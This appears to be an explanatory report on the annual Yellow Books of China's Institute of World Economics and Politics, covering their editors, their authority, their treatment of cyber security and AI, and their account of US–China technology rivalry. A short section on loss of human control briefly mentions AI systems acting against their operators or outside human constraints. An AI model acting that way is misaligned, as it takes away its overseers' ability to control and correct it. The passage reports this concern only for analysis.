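# The Yellow Books of China's Institute of World Economics and Politics on international security and technology

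## What are the IWEP Yellow Books, and who writes them?

The Institute of World Economics and Politics (IWEP) in Beijing compiles two annual reports known as the Yellow Books, one on international politics and security and one on the world economy. IWEP is part of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state academy directly under the State Council, China's cabinet. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes CASS as China's leading think tank for social science and philosophy. CASS has institutes for fields such as history, economics, political science and area studies, and a division for Marxist studies. *Global Governance in a Globalized World* (Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, 2021) is the programme of a CASS forum that IWEP co-organised in September 2021 to mark fifty years since the People's Republic took China's seat at the United Nations.

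The volume on politics and security (the Security Yellow Book for short) is titled 全球政治与安全报告 ("Report on Global Politics and Security") and appears under the series name 国际形势黄皮书 ("Yellow Book on the International Situation"). Its English title is *Annual Report on International Politics and Security*. The companion volume, the Economy Yellow Book, is titled 世界经济形势分析与预测 (in English, *World Economy Analysis and Forecast*) and appears under the series name 世界经济黄皮书. The colour identifies a family of annual reports from the Social Sciences Academic Press, CASS's own publishing house.

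The Security Yellow Book is easy to confuse with the *Blue Book on the International Situation and China's Diplomacy*, which covers almost the same subject. The Yellow Books come from an academy, whereas the China Institute of International Studies, the Foreign Ministry's think tank, writes the Blue Book, which also has a different publisher and layout. The institute launched its latest volume in Beijing on 29 July 2026. According to a report in the army's newspaper by Xu (2026), *《国际形势和中国外交蓝皮书（2025/2026）》在京发布*, that volume explains the year's innovations in "Xi Jinping Thought on Diplomacy", analyses the international situation and sets out the achievements of Chinese foreign policy in 2025.

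### Contents and editors

Readers without Chinese can most easily read the Security Yellow Book in its 2012 English edition, which Paths International published in Reading, England. *Annual report on international politics and security 2012* (Li, Zhang and Li, 2012) has 233 pages and three chief editors, Li Shenming, Zhang Yuyan and Li Shaojun. Paths International presented it as the first title in a new English series. An online bookseller's listing for the *Annual Report on International Politics and Security 2012 (English Edition)* includes a fourth name, Liu Yanni, without a role, and shows six parts.

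Part I is the general report, a single chapter of "analysis and outlook" on international politics and security. Part II has one chapter on relations among the powerful states and one on China's relations with its neighbours. Part III covers security in the narrow sense, with one chapter on significant armed conflicts and another on the military situation. The remaining three parts cover, in order, "hot" international issues, international organisations and political parties, and theories of international relations. The last part reflects the book's academic origins, since a government's annual threat assessment would be unlikely to end with a review of theory.

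The general report in the 2012 edition covers 2009/10, and the chapters on armed conflict and the military situation cover 2009–2010, although the cover is dated 2012 and Paths International advertised the book as a guide to 2012 "and beyond". The edition is therefore not a reliable source for IWEP's view of events in 2011 or 2012. The English text is most likely a translation of an earlier Chinese volume.

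The gap is smaller and more regular in the Economy Yellow Book. The publisher's page for *World Economy Analysis and Forecast (2021)* describes a general report on 2019–2020, and the newest dated items in the book's reference list are from mid-October 2020, so the authors were finishing their chapters in the last months of 2020. The next volume reviews 2020–2021 and is dated December 2021. The year in the title is therefore roughly the year the authors are looking ahead to, and the evidence comes from the year before, excluding its last few weeks. A technology or an export rule that appeared in November would normally have to wait for the next edition.

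The 2021 volume has the same general build as the security one. After the general report comes a block of chapters on countries and regions:

- the United States, Europe and Japan;
- the Asia-Pacific, India and Russia;
- Latin America, and West Asia and Africa together;
- China's own macroeconomy.

The next chapters cover trade, finance, foreign direct investment and commodity markets, and one covers the economic issues that think tanks around the world were following. The "hot issues" at the end, all from the pandemic year, were the rebuilding of global supply chains, swings in the oil price, trading halts on the US stock market, African sovereign debt and unemployment.

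Researchers sign their own chapters, and the reference list of the 2021 edition cites chapters from earlier editions by author. Some of those chapters' titles state a conclusion. Zhou Xuezhi's chapter on Japan in the 2020 edition describes the country's longest post-war expansion as walking on thin ice, while Dong Yan and Lu Ting's chapter on Europe is subtitled "downside risks continue to increase". Authors also keep their subjects from year to year. Wang Bijun wrote on foreign direct investment for the 2018 edition and again, with Chen Yinmo, for the 2020 one.

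Zhang Yuyan has edited volumes in both series, as one of three chief editors of the 2012 English security volume and as chief editor of the Economy Yellow Book for 2018 and 2020. The author notes in *中国的和平发展道路*, a book by Zhang and Feng Weijiang on China's "path of peaceful development", describe Zhang as an economist of institutions, president of the China Society of World Economics and chief editor of three journals, including *World Economics and Politics* (世界经济与政治) and *International Economic Review*. Feng then headed IWEP's section for international political economy and later became a deputy director. The people in charge of the Yellow Books have thus also had a large say in what Chinese academic journals publish on the same subjects.

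### The 2026 editions

IWEP launched the 2026 editions of both books in Beijing on 17 March 2026. This account is based on Yang's (2026) report of the launch, *China injects stability into turbulent world, experts say*, in the state-owned newspaper *China Daily*, so most of the wording is a journalist's English paraphrase of the Chinese text.

The Security Yellow Book for 2026 mainly argues that multipolarity, a distribution of power among several major states instead of one or two, has gone from an inevitable trend to an undeniable fact, and that the US administration's overhaul of its foreign policy sped up the change. It warns that a multipolar era does not by itself bring an "equal and orderly" multipolar world. It also does not expect calm, and points to political and security disruptions of varying severity in different regions.

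Two IWEP research fellows spoke, one for each subject. Xiao He discussed the strain on the UN-centred international system and presented China's Global Governance Initiative, Beijing's proposal for reforming international institutions, as the answer. Gao Lingyun forecast that world growth would slow to 3 percent in 2026. Yang attributes that forecast to Gao personally and does not say whether the figure also appears in the Economy Yellow Book. The economic volume also includes artificial intelligence among the structural forces reshaping the world economy.

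By early December 2026, IWEP appeared not to have announced a 2027 edition of either book. This does not indicate a break in the series, because the 2026 volumes were launched in March.

### What authority the books carry

CASS, a state academy, employs the institute's researchers and its own press prints the Yellow Books, so they are not independent of the Chinese government. But no ministry issues them, and they do not commit the government to anything. The Communist Party is also organised within the academy. For instance, according to the Marxism Research Network's notice on the *Yellow Book on the International Communist Movement*, Xin Xiangyang was both director of CASS's Institute of Marxism Studies and secretary of its Party committee when co-editing that institute's own Yellow Book. Paths International advertised the contributors to the *Annual report on international politics and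 security 2012* (2012) as "key Chinese advisers and academics", but this is sales copy and poor evidence that anyone in government took their advice.

The books can therefore be read either as expert judgement that happens to come from a state institute or as an elaboration of official policy. In the second reading, the leadership supplies the concepts and conclusions, and the scholars supply the reasons and detail.

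An article by Feng is an example of the second kind of work. CASS published it on 16 June 2022, separately from the Yellow Books. It discusses the Global Security Initiative, the proposal on international security that Xi Jinping had announced that April in a speech to the Boao Forum, a yearly conference in southern China. The Initiative's six commitments include respect for sovereignty and for the UN Charter, peaceful settlement of disputes, and "indivisible security", the principle that no state should make itself safe at the expense of others. The sixth commitment covers shared problems such as terrorism, climate change, cyber security and biosecurity. The foreign minister gave the official explanation within days of Xi's speech, in Wang (2022), *Acting on the Global Security Initiative to Safeguard World Peace and Tranquility*.

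In *The Theoretical Foundation of the Global Security Initiative*, Feng argues that the Initiative's six commitments follow from the "holistic view of national security", a doctrine that Xi put forward in 2014 and that extends security well beyond territory and armies. Feng first traces the commitments to two earlier lists: the "ten adherences", in which Xi summed up the doctrine in 2020, and the "five coordinations", which a Party resolution added in 2021. For example, Feng matches the Party's call to coordinate traditional and non-traditional security to the commitment to act on both kinds of threat.

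The second half of the argument is closer to ordinary political theory. Feng describes five features of national security today and draws part of the Initiative out of each:

1. States protect non-material interests, such as their institutions and reputation, as well as material ones, and they rank these interests differently. They therefore need a common rule, which Feng finds in the UN Charter.
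2. Security is a present condition and also the capacity to keep it up. Hence the word "sustainable" in the first commitment.
3. Security has an objective and a subjective side. A state that is safe but feels threatened may strike first, so others should take its concerns seriously.
4. A country's security depends on that of others. Feng objects here that the United States limits common security to "like-minded" allies.
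5. The domains of security change over time. Feng's list runs from military affairs and the economy to space, the deep sea, the polar regions and artificial intelligence, and trouble in any of them can spread to the core of territory, people and state.

Some of this is real analysis. The third point summarises the security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself frightens its neighbours. Feng also compares two competing definitions of security, one recognisably the American journalist Walter Lippmann's, and then combines them. But all the reasoning favours the Initiative. Feng considers no case in which two of the six commitments conflict, as they do when one state's "legitimate security concerns" are about a neighbour's sovereign choice of allies. Such a conflict was a real possibility in June 2022, four months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The article ends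 by praising the Initiative as a Chinese contribution to the world.

Other Chinese scholars have written in the same way, so the article is not evidence that IWEP is especially close to the leadership. Yu (2024), writing from Peking University in *全球安全倡议*, also treats the Initiative as the holistic view applied to international affairs, and notes that the doctrine's list of key domains had grown from 11 to 20. A vice-president of CICIR, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, defended the Initiative and recommended three strategies for promoting it in an article that appears in English as CSIS's *Global Security Initiative*. Petrovsky (2023), a Russian scholar of China, surveyed this literature in *«Инициатива в области глобальной безопасности» глазами китайских политологов* and found that the Chinese scholars tie each stage of the Initiative to Xi's speeches and writings.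 Petrovsky calls the result a kind of codification of Xi's ideas.

Traces of the same habit appear in and around the Yellow Books. The 2026 security volume uses a set phrase of Chinese diplomacy, an "equal and orderly" multipolar world, and Xiao recommended a government initiative at the launch. The reference list of the 2021 Economy Yellow Book includes an article by Zhang on the "great changes unseen in a century", one of Xi's best-known phrases.

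But the list is also the best evidence for reading the books as expert work. It consists overwhelmingly of sources that an economist anywhere would use: IMF, World Bank and OECD reports, central bank releases, US congressional budget projections and Japanese bank forecasts. The only speeches on it are by Jerome Powell and Loretta Mester of the US Federal Reserve, not by Chinese leaders. The authors sign their work and make forecasts that can turn out wrong, as Gao's 3 percent may. When Xu describes the Foreign Ministry institute's Blue Book, the first thing he mentions is its part on the leader's thought. Neither the 2012 security Yellow Book nor the 2021 economic one has such a part.

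The expert reading therefore looks sound for most of the Economy Yellow Book. The Security Yellow Book is harder to classify because the leadership has a declared position on its subject, and the official vocabulary limits what an author is likely to conclude. Authors still make choices within those limits. For example, saying that multipolarity has already arrived and that Washington hastened it is a more definite claim than the stock phrase requires. An editor or a superior may have changed the text, however, so we can't tell from a signed chapter how much of such a claim is the author's own. There seems to be no public account of how CASS or its press reviews the manuscripts before printing.

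## How have the reports treated cyber security and artificial intelligence over the years?

None of the known chapter titles in the 2012 Security Yellow Book mentions cyber security or AI, while the 2026 Economy Yellow Book lists AI among the forces reshaping the world economy. The two books cover different subjects, so this difference does not show a trend. This account does not cover the Security Yellow Books for 2013 to 2025, and press coverage of the 2026 volume's launch reports nothing from it on either topic. Most of the evidence about how IWEP researchers think about cyberspace comes from articles that one of them, Lang Ping, published separately.

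### The editions

Library records for the 2012 volume by Li and colleagues list only the first five chapters and the heading of Part IV, on "hot" international issues. None of the five titles mentions technology, but a later chapter could cover cyber security, as could the chapter on the international military situation. Relevant events in the period the volume reviews, 2009–2010, included Google's public dispute with China over hacking, the creation of US Cyber Command and the discovery of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

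According to the online bookseller's description, the book by Li and colleagues discusses "emerging security challenges", but the description doesn't specify any. The description is weak evidence of what the chapters contain, because it misidentifies the book as an analysis of trends in 2012.

Three later events would be good tests of how quickly the editors took up new technology: Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in June 2013, the disputes over Chinese 5G equipment from 2018 to 2020, and the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. If the security volumes follow the same schedule as the Economy Yellow Book, the 2014 volume would be the first with time to cover Snowden's disclosures, and the 2024 volume the first with time to cover ChatGPT. It is unclear whether either has a chapter on the subject.

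The 2021 Economy Yellow Book is the one piece of indirect evidence for the 5G years. It has no chapter devoted to technology, and the nearest subject is the rebuilding of global supply chains. Any discussion of 5G would probably be in that chapter or the one on the United States, but the chapter list alone does not show whether the book discusses it.

The 2026 Economy Yellow Book is the only edition here that makes a definite claim about AI. According to Yang, the book describes AI as a revolutionary technology that will foster new industries and sources of growth, and have far-reaching effects on the global division of labour, employment structures and international rules. This is mainly an economist's view of AI, as a source of production and therefore, indirectly, of national power. The mention of international rules is ambiguous. It could mean that AI needs rules of its own, or that AI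 will change existing rules, for instance on trade. The wording of the launch report fits the second reading slightly better, because it lists rules among the things AI will affect.

Yang reports no passage from either 2026 volume on AI as a weapon or a means of cyberattack. But a short news story about two long books leaves out nearly everything in them, and the security volume may well have a chapter on one or both subjects.

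| Edition | Chapter on technology | Author | Main claim about technology | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, 2012 (reviews 2009–2010) | None among the first five chapters; later titles unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Library records |
| Security, 2013–2025 | Not consulted | Not consulted | Not consulted | None |
| Economy, 2021 | None by title; nearest is supply chains | Unknown | Unknown | Publisher's page |
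| Security, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None reported | Newspaper report of the launch |
| Economy, 2026 | Unknown; AI appears among the structural forces | Unknown | AI creates industries and growth, and affects the division of labour, jobs and international rules | Newspaper report of the launch |

### Lang Ping's articles on rules for cyberspace

IWEP researchers were writing about these subjects outside the Yellow Books well before 2026. Feng's June 2022 article on the Global Security Initiative, for example, included AI in its list of security domains five months before ChatGPT was released. Lang's work is more specialised. The programme of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' September 2021 forum lists Lang as a senior fellow and head of IWEP's National Security Division. None of the three articles below matches a known Yellow Book chapter, so they are evidence of one researcher's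 views, not of the books' contents.

Lang's 2014 article on rules for cyberspace divides the international argument into two contests, one between the United States and Europe and another in which they side together against China and Russia. Events at the time fit this division fairly well. Snowden's disclosures had set European governments against Washington over surveillance and personal data, yet both sides opposed the code of conduct for information security that China, Russia and two Central Asian states had proposed at the United Nations in 2011. If Lang's division is right, a transatlantic settlement on data would not resolve the larger dispute over how much authority a state has over the internet.

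*China's 'Sovereign Internet'* (2014), a blog post from June of that year, summarises an article in the Party newspaper *People's Daily* that presents the Chinese side of that larger dispute. The article defends cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state has authority over the internet and data within its territory, on the grounds that cables and servers are located in particular countries and that users and internet companies each have a home country. It concludes that each state may control its own part of the internet and that others have no right to interfere.

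The argument is stronger for the cables than for the messages they carry. A message between two countries uses infrastructure in both, so the location of the equipment does not determine whose rules apply. The *People's Daily* article also acknowledged that countries need some consensus on boundaries and conduct, and the blog post cites Lang as saying that no country can meet the challenges of cyberspace alone. Sovereignty and cooperation are compatible in principle, but cooperation requires a state to accept some limits on its sovereignty.

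Eight years later Lang had a different way of dividing the subject. In an opinion article for *China Daily*'s global edition, Lang (2022), in *Virtual defense*, distinguished two "logics" behind international rules for cyberspace:

- Under the technical logic, countries make rules to solve security problems that technology causes.
- Under the geopolitical logic, they make rules to distribute interests among themselves and to shape the international order.

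A rule that requires companies to report serious software flaws would be an example of the first, and a rule that excludes a rival's suppliers an example of the second. In practice many rules belong to both. A government that bans foreign network equipment may have found a real weakness in it and may also want to help its own manufacturers, and outsiders often can't tell how much each motive mattered. Lang's 2014 division sorted countries into camps, whereas the 2022 one sorts their reasons, and a single government can have both kinds. Lang concluded that cyberspace urgently needed security norms because the field was growing more political. But the same trend makes it harder for countries to agree on them.

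By 2026 Lang had turned to AI, writing an article with Zhang Mengxi on American and other Western think tanks' research on AI governance. It appeared in the first issue of *Global AI Innovative Governance*, a journal from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. The 28-page article is in the opening part, on the general landscape and frameworks (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026). The journal's contents page lists no affiliations, so it does not confirm that Lang was still at IWEP. The article resembles a chapter in the 2021 economic Yellow Book that surveyed what think tanks around the world were studying, though that chapter covered economic issues.

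An article by Xu Peixi, in the same issue as Lang and Zhang's, compares two tracks of UN debate: the arms-control talks on lethal autonomous weapons and the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Chinese scholars were thus discussing both military and civilian rules for AI in the year of the latest Yellow Books.

### The official line in 2025 and 2026

On 12 May 2025, ten months before the 2026 launch, the State Council Information Office set out the government's general position on security in a white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*. Erickson (2025), in *New White Paper*, posted it with a rough English translation and called the chapter on China's national security system perhaps the most interesting. In the Chinese text, the second chapter presents the "holistic view of national security" as the guide to policy. Its headings name the security of the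 people as the purpose and put political security first. In Chinese official usage, "political security" means above all the security of the Party's rule and the socialist system.

The headings of the first two chapters do not mention AI or cyber security, though, as with the Yellow Books, the text may still discuss either topic. The headings show an order of priorities into which any new technology has to fit.

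Some of the white paper's official language was also used at the 2026 launch. The title of the white paper's first chapter refers to China injecting "certainty and stability" into a turbulent world, and Gao spoke at the launch of China injecting stability into the global recovery. Yang's report appeared under the headline "China injects stability into turbulent world", but the headline is the newspaper's, and neither phrase comes from a Yellow Book.

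China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is much more specific about AI. Its *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age*, published on 22 July 2026, treats AI first of all as a cyber risk. The ministry argues that AI and other emerging technologies make it easier for countries to attack each other's networks and expose critical infrastructure to high risks. It adds that the taboo on cyber warfare "has been openly broken", without naming who broke it. It asks all states to apply the UN Charter in cyberspace and not to target each other's critical infrastructure, including energy, transport, water, finance, public services and the defence industry.

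The paper also extends the older argument about sovereignty, which the *People's Daily* based in 2014 on infrastructure, users and companies. The ministry's term "digital sovereignty" now includes each country's right to choose its own path of AI development and its own AI technologies, products and services. The ministry says no country "should be forced to take sides". This makes sovereignty an argument about markets too, because the right to choose AI products includes the right to choose Chinese ones.

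The ministry calls for global standards and a global system to test and assess the risk levels of large AI models. It does not specify which risks the tests should cover, who would run them or what should happen to a model that fails. The proposal would follow Lang's technical logic, but the ministry makes it in the same sentence as a warning against using AI to pursue hegemony. The ministry wants governments to lead, with other parties taking part, and opposes both governance by small groups of countries and the replacement of state governance by private governance. A testing system on these terms would need broad agreement among governments, and company-run testing could at most supplement it.

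The passage on AI in the 2026 Economy Yellow Book focuses on growth, jobs and the division of labour, whereas this paper starts from attacks on networks and does not mention employment. Both discuss supply chains. In Yang's paraphrase, the Yellow Book describes an "accelerated restructuring", a neutral term, while the ministry says that someone is cutting the chains deliberately. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of document, since economists were writing a forecast and diplomats were stating a negotiating position. The security volume would be a closer comparison.

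### Loss of human control over AI

There is no evidence so far that any edition discusses the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI systems. Yang reports no such discussion in the 2026 volumes, and it is unclear what most other editions contain. The Foreign Ministry's paper does not mention the danger either. It focuses on how states and other attackers use AI, although its proposed tests of large models could in principle cover a model that acts against its operators' wishes.

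Some AI researchers warn that advanced systems could come to act outside human constraints. They also warn that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors, could threaten human survival.

The ministry's paper and the Economy Yellow Book deal with other dangers, in which people remain in charge of the technology. The ministry's paper covers the misuse of AI by states, and the Economy Yellow Book covers AI's effects on work and trade. Rules against attacking power grids would do little about a model that its own developers could not control. A shared system for testing models might help if the tests checked for such behaviour.

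IWEP launched the 2026 volumes in March, four months before the ministry published its paper, so they could not include a response to the paper's proposal for testing models. The 2027 editions will be the first that can.

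## How do the reports explain US–China competition over technology?

In the 2025 Security Yellow Book, Xiao He attributes the rivalry to a shift in relative power. Xiao argues that, as China and other developing countries catch up, the United States is trying to keep its dominant position by organising other countries into blocs and restricting Chinese trade and access to technology. Earlier editions treated technology as one ingredient of national strength, and press reports on them mention no American campaign to hold China back. The 2026 edition also criticises Washington, but describes US policy as speeding up multipolarity instead of obstructing it.

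### Before the trade conflict of 2018

The 2010 edition, which CASS released in December 2009, scored 11 countries on "comprehensive national power", a Chinese measure that combines a state's material and political strengths. Quam (2025), in *PRC Conceptions of Comprehensive National Power*, calls it a central framework that the Communist Party uses to measure progress towards its strategic goals. According to Huanqiu (2009), in *社科院黄皮书称中国综合国力世界排名第七*, the index had five direct components: territory and resources, population, economy, military, and science and technology. Four other scores covered social development, sustainability, domestic politics and security, and contributions to the world. The United States ranked first, Japan second and China seventh.

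According to *中国综合国力排第七* (*Zhengzhou Evening News*, 2009), the book described technology as the main factor in how advanced a country's economy and armed forces are, so it already treated technology as a source of other kinds of power. It ranked the United States first on technology and China eighth. Neither news report mentions American restrictions, though both focus on the rankings.

The index measured military technology poorly. China came second in military strength with 33.3 points out of 100, far behind the United States with 90.08 and just ahead of Russia with 31.8. The published sub-scores fit weights of 60 percent for spending, 20 percent for personnel and 20 percent for weapons. China had the most soldiers, so 20 of its 33.3 points came from personnel. The weapons score counted warheads, tanks, fighters and ships without adjusting for quality, although Li Shaojun, who wrote the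 military part, pointed out that American weapons were far better than Chinese ones.

Three years later, the editors used relative power to explain China's conflict with Japan rather than the United States. *CNP Part III*, by Quam of the US military's Indo-Pacific Command, cites a Yellow Book of December 2012 that attributed the two countries' worsening relations to a "reversal" of comprehensive national power and described improvement as unlikely. The volume was probably the 2013 edition, if the editors kept to their December schedule. By this reasoning, friction follows when one state overtakes another, whatever either government intends. Xiao later explained American policy in much the same way.

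### Blocs and decoupling in the 2025 edition

*2024年全球政治与安全形势* ("The global political and security situation in 2024"; Xiao, 2024) reviews the year in the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs Journal*, a Chinese quarterly. Xiao heads IWEP's foreign policy research office. According to a closing note, the article is an excerpt from Xiao's chapter in the 2025 Security Yellow Book, edited by Zhang Yuyan and Zou Zhibo. It therefore shows some of what the book contains, but the full chapter may cover more.

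Xiao describes a general trend towards multipolarity, opposed by an American "counter-current" that defends US hegemony. In Xiao's account, Washington wants to split the world into Western, Eastern and Southern camps. It uses regional conflicts and ideological disputes to draw other Western states closer and to compete for influence in the South, then uses the resulting groups to contain China and blockade Russia. Xiao's examples include NATO's admission of Sweden and the first summit of the United States, Japan and the Philippines.

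The excerpt does not explain why blocs work against multipolarity, but presumably it is because a pole has to be able to act independently. If Germany or Japan follows Washington on trade and security, the world has fewer independent centres of power, even though neither country has become weaker.

Some of Xiao's evidence doesn't fit this account well. Xiao writes that the United States instigated the European Union's tariff increase on Chinese electric cars, but also notes that France, Italy and Poland voted for the increase while Germany and Hungary voted against it. He adds that the French president wanted to "rebalance" economic relations with China. European governments had their own carmakers to protect, and they disagreed about how to do it.

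Xiao also describes NATO's growth as bloc-building, but describes the growth of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, two groups in which China is a leading member, as solidarity. There is a real difference, since unlike NATO, neither of these groups obliges its members to defend one another. But Xiao also praises China and Russia for working together against hegemony, and American officials could easily see that as bloc-building.

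Xiao discusses technology mainly as part of what he calls "bloc-style decoupling", in which the United States cuts its economic ties with China and gets its partners to do the same. Almost all his examples come from green industry. In April 2024 the US treasury secretary complained of Chinese overcapacity in new energy. In September the United States finalized tariffs of 100 percent on electric cars, 50 percent on solar cells and 25 percent on steel, aluminium, car batteries and critical minerals. It also ended a tariff exemption for solar panels from four Southeast Asian countries and pressed Mexico to raise its own duties, which Xiao interprets as ways to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the tariffs. He concludes that the United States and Europe would rather slow the world's energy transition than accept China's lead in it.

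Xiao writes only that the Biden administration limited its easing of tensions to avoiding direct military conflict, while its economic containment and "technology blockade" of China kept growing. The excerpt does not mention chips, which is surprising in a review of 2024, two years into the most ambitious chip export controls the United States had ever imposed.

### The case for and against the chip controls

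Washington announced those controls in October 2022. Nordin (2023) explains in *EU-U.S. Convergence on China Chip Sanctions* that they covered the whole supply chain, including exports by allies. China lost access to advanced components containing US technology and to the equipment for making them. The US Commerce Department justified the rules on national security grounds, arguing that China could use advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including nuclear ones, to speed up military decisions and to carry out surveillance that violates human rights. The US government justified the 2024 tariffs by citing Chinese subsidies and unfair practices in acquiring foreign technology.

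Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, responded to the chip controls the next day by accusing the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its "technological hegemony" and of maliciously blocking Chinese companies (quoted in Tricontinental Institute, 2023, *能阅读此文要感谢半导体*). She also argued that the controls would harm American companies and global supply chains. Xiao's term "technology blockade" is close to the ministry's language.

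The two governments disagree mainly about the motive for the controls, which can't be inferred from their effects. The same chips can train a commercial chatbot or a military system, so a rule that keeps them from the Chinese army also keeps them from Chinese businesses. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, described the purpose more broadly than the Commerce Department did. USCC's *U.S.-China Bilateral and China's External Economic and Trade Relations* (2023) refers to controls "designed to stifle China's access" to advanced semiconductor technologies.

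USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) found that Chinese leaders wanted self-sufficiency in "chokepoint" technologies partly because they saw the world as increasingly hostile and partly to prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan. Controls intended to make such a conflict less dangerous to the United States can therefore also give China more reason to prepare for one.

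Other Chinese scholars have analysed the controls in much more detail than Xiao. Zhao (2023), of Fudan University, argues in *地缘技术视角下的美国对华芯片遏压* that Washington wants to widen its lead by subsidising American production, restricting exports and investment, and building a "chip alliance". Zhao also identifies weaknesses in the policy, such as disputes within the US chip industry, between chip companies and the government, and between Washington and its allies. If Zhao is right, the blocs are less united than Xiao's account suggests.

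Little evidence is available on how the Economy Yellow Book treats export controls. The 2026 edition links serious uncertainty to geopolitical conflict and the restructuring of supply chains, but Yang does not report any passage on chips or US restrictions.

### How Xiao measures power

Xiao's argument depends on the claim that China is still gaining on the United States. The most familiar measure, gross domestic product (GDP) at market exchange rates, showed the opposite for 2024, so Xiao uses purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in price levels.

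| Measure | China | United States | China as a percentage of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP at market exchange rates, 2024 forecast | $18.53 trillion | $28.78 trillion | About 64.36, down from 65.02 in 2023 |
| GDP at PPP, figures labelled 2023 | 34.64 trillion international dollars | 27.36 trillion international dollars | About 126.6, up from 123.42 |

Xiao has good reason to distrust the first row. China's economy was growing faster than America's in real terms, so the fall of about two-thirds of a percentage point came from inflation and the exchange rate. Xiao complains that Western policy circles still use the figure to argue that the East has stopped rising.

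The second row has a problem with dates. Xiao writes that the ratio "will" rise to about 126.6 percent, but that number comes from dividing two figures he labels 2023. So the increase from 123.42 percent seems to have happened between 2022 and 2023, a year before the fall in the first row. If so, the table does not show the two measures moving in opposite directions in the same year.

PPP is the better guide to what a Chinese AI company spends on engineers and on building data centres, because the company pays Chinese prices for both. Market exchange rates are more relevant to imported chips and machinery, which it buys at world prices, though neither measure accounts for the US government's refusal to license some chips.

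Xiao's remaining evidence is about manufacturing. China had 29 percent of world industrial production, 64 percent of the market for new-energy passenger cars, 59.3 percent of the market for solar panels and 44.2 percent of the market for wind turbines. Six Chinese companies supplied 64.9 percent of the world's vehicle batteries in the first half of 2024. Xiao concludes that nothing can stop China's total economic strength from catching up with and overtaking America's. Many Chinese scholars are similarly confident. Von Sydow (2026) surveyed their published forecasts in *China rises in an unstable world* and found that they expect China to take the lead in developing and adopting new technology.

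None of these figures directly measures AI capability, such as the supply of advanced chips, the computing power available for training, the quality of the leading models or the number of researchers able to build them. A country can make most of the world's solar panels and still be short of computing power. The 2010 edition at least gave technology its own score, whereas the 2025 excerpt infers technological strength from GDP and market shares.

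A more direct measure is the index that Harvard's Belfer Center published in June 2025, which scored 25 countries on AI, biotechnology, semiconductors, space and quantum technology. The Center treated such technologies as a core part of national power. A Chinese think tank translated the index the following month as *2025年关键与新兴技术指数报告* (2025), hoping to help government departments. The index came out too late for the 2025 Yellow Book but in time for the 2026 edition.

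Xiao is more careful about the developing countries as a group. Their share of world GDP was expected to rise only from 41.45 to 41.74 percent. He acknowledges that the weight of emerging economies other than China and India has been declining since 2011. This weakens the argument for multipolarity, because much of the "collective rise" of the South is the rise of China and India.

### Rivalry and AI governance

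Xiao argues that rivalry makes global problems worse and harder to solve. When countries divide into camps, they cooperate less, so the problems grow and require more effort from the large states. But some governments treat this need as a chance to gain an advantage over their rivals. Xiao applies the argument to climate change, international institutions and new technology, so at least one Security Yellow Book between 2013 and 2025 discussed AI.

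The evidence on AI is mixed. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese-led one on narrowing the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries. Both passed without a vote, which suggests that the rivals could still agree on general principles. Xiao cites the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 as evidence of division, saying that it excluded non-Western countries and treated China and Russia as sources of risk. The claim about exclusion is wrong for the summit as a whole, since India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia signed the ministers' statement, but it is closer to true of the smaller leaders' session.

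### The 2026 edition and the Blue Book

According to Yang, the 2026 edition criticises a US return to "blatant unilateralism and power politics" and an attempt to turn the Western Hemisphere into an American sphere of influence. The 2025 edition described Washington as holding multipolarity back by gathering allies, while the 2026 edition describes it as speeding multipolarity up by overhauling its foreign policy. The two claims are compatible if the new administration was driving away the partners its predecessor had gathered, but Yang does not report the book's reasoning.

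The Foreign Ministry think tank's *Blue Book* for 2025/2026 makes similar complaints. Wang and Li (2026), in *CIIS unveils annual diplomatic blue book*, report that it condemns unilateralism, hegemony and bullying and warns of a return to the "law of the jungle". Neither their summary of the book nor Xu's names the United States as the offender, whereas the Yellow Book does. A diplomatic institute has more reason to avoid naming a government with which its ministry is negotiating.

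The two institutes also explain events differently. Xiao mentions Xi's diplomacy, but he derives the rivalry from economic data. According to Wang and Li's summary, the Blue Book credits "head-of-state diplomacy" with guiding China through the year, and recommends relations among major countries based on peaceful coexistence, overall stability and balanced development. Neither report on the Blue Book mentions export controls or AI.

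The Yellow Books also contain little advice for China. The 2025 excerpt has none, and at the 2026 launch Xiao promoted the government's existing initiative on global governance. Wang and Jiang (2026), researchers at another CASS institute, are more explicit. In *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹*, they expect a long "strategic stalemate" that could end in stability or confrontation, and they present greater strategic stability with Washington as China's aim.

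### What happened after March 2026

Relations improved two months after the launch, when Donald Trump made a state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first by an American president since 2017. The visit followed a meeting in Busan in October 2025 that produced a tariff truce and a pause in Chinese export controls on critical minerals and rare earths. ShanghaiTech University's strategy note *中美元首会晤后* (2026) called this easing fragile because it left the structural disputes unresolved.

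At the May meeting the two presidents agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, describe it as a resumption of talks that began in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, shares Xiao He's worry that rivalry is crowding out cooperation, but offers practical remedies, including channels for communicating about major AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. According to CISS, the Tsinghua centre that published the report, by early November 2026 the presidents had exchanged visits within six months and proposed a relationship of "constructive" strategic stability.

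Even so, the US restrictions continued. In November 2026, a new rule restricted remote access, through which companies rent time abroad on advanced chips they cannot import.

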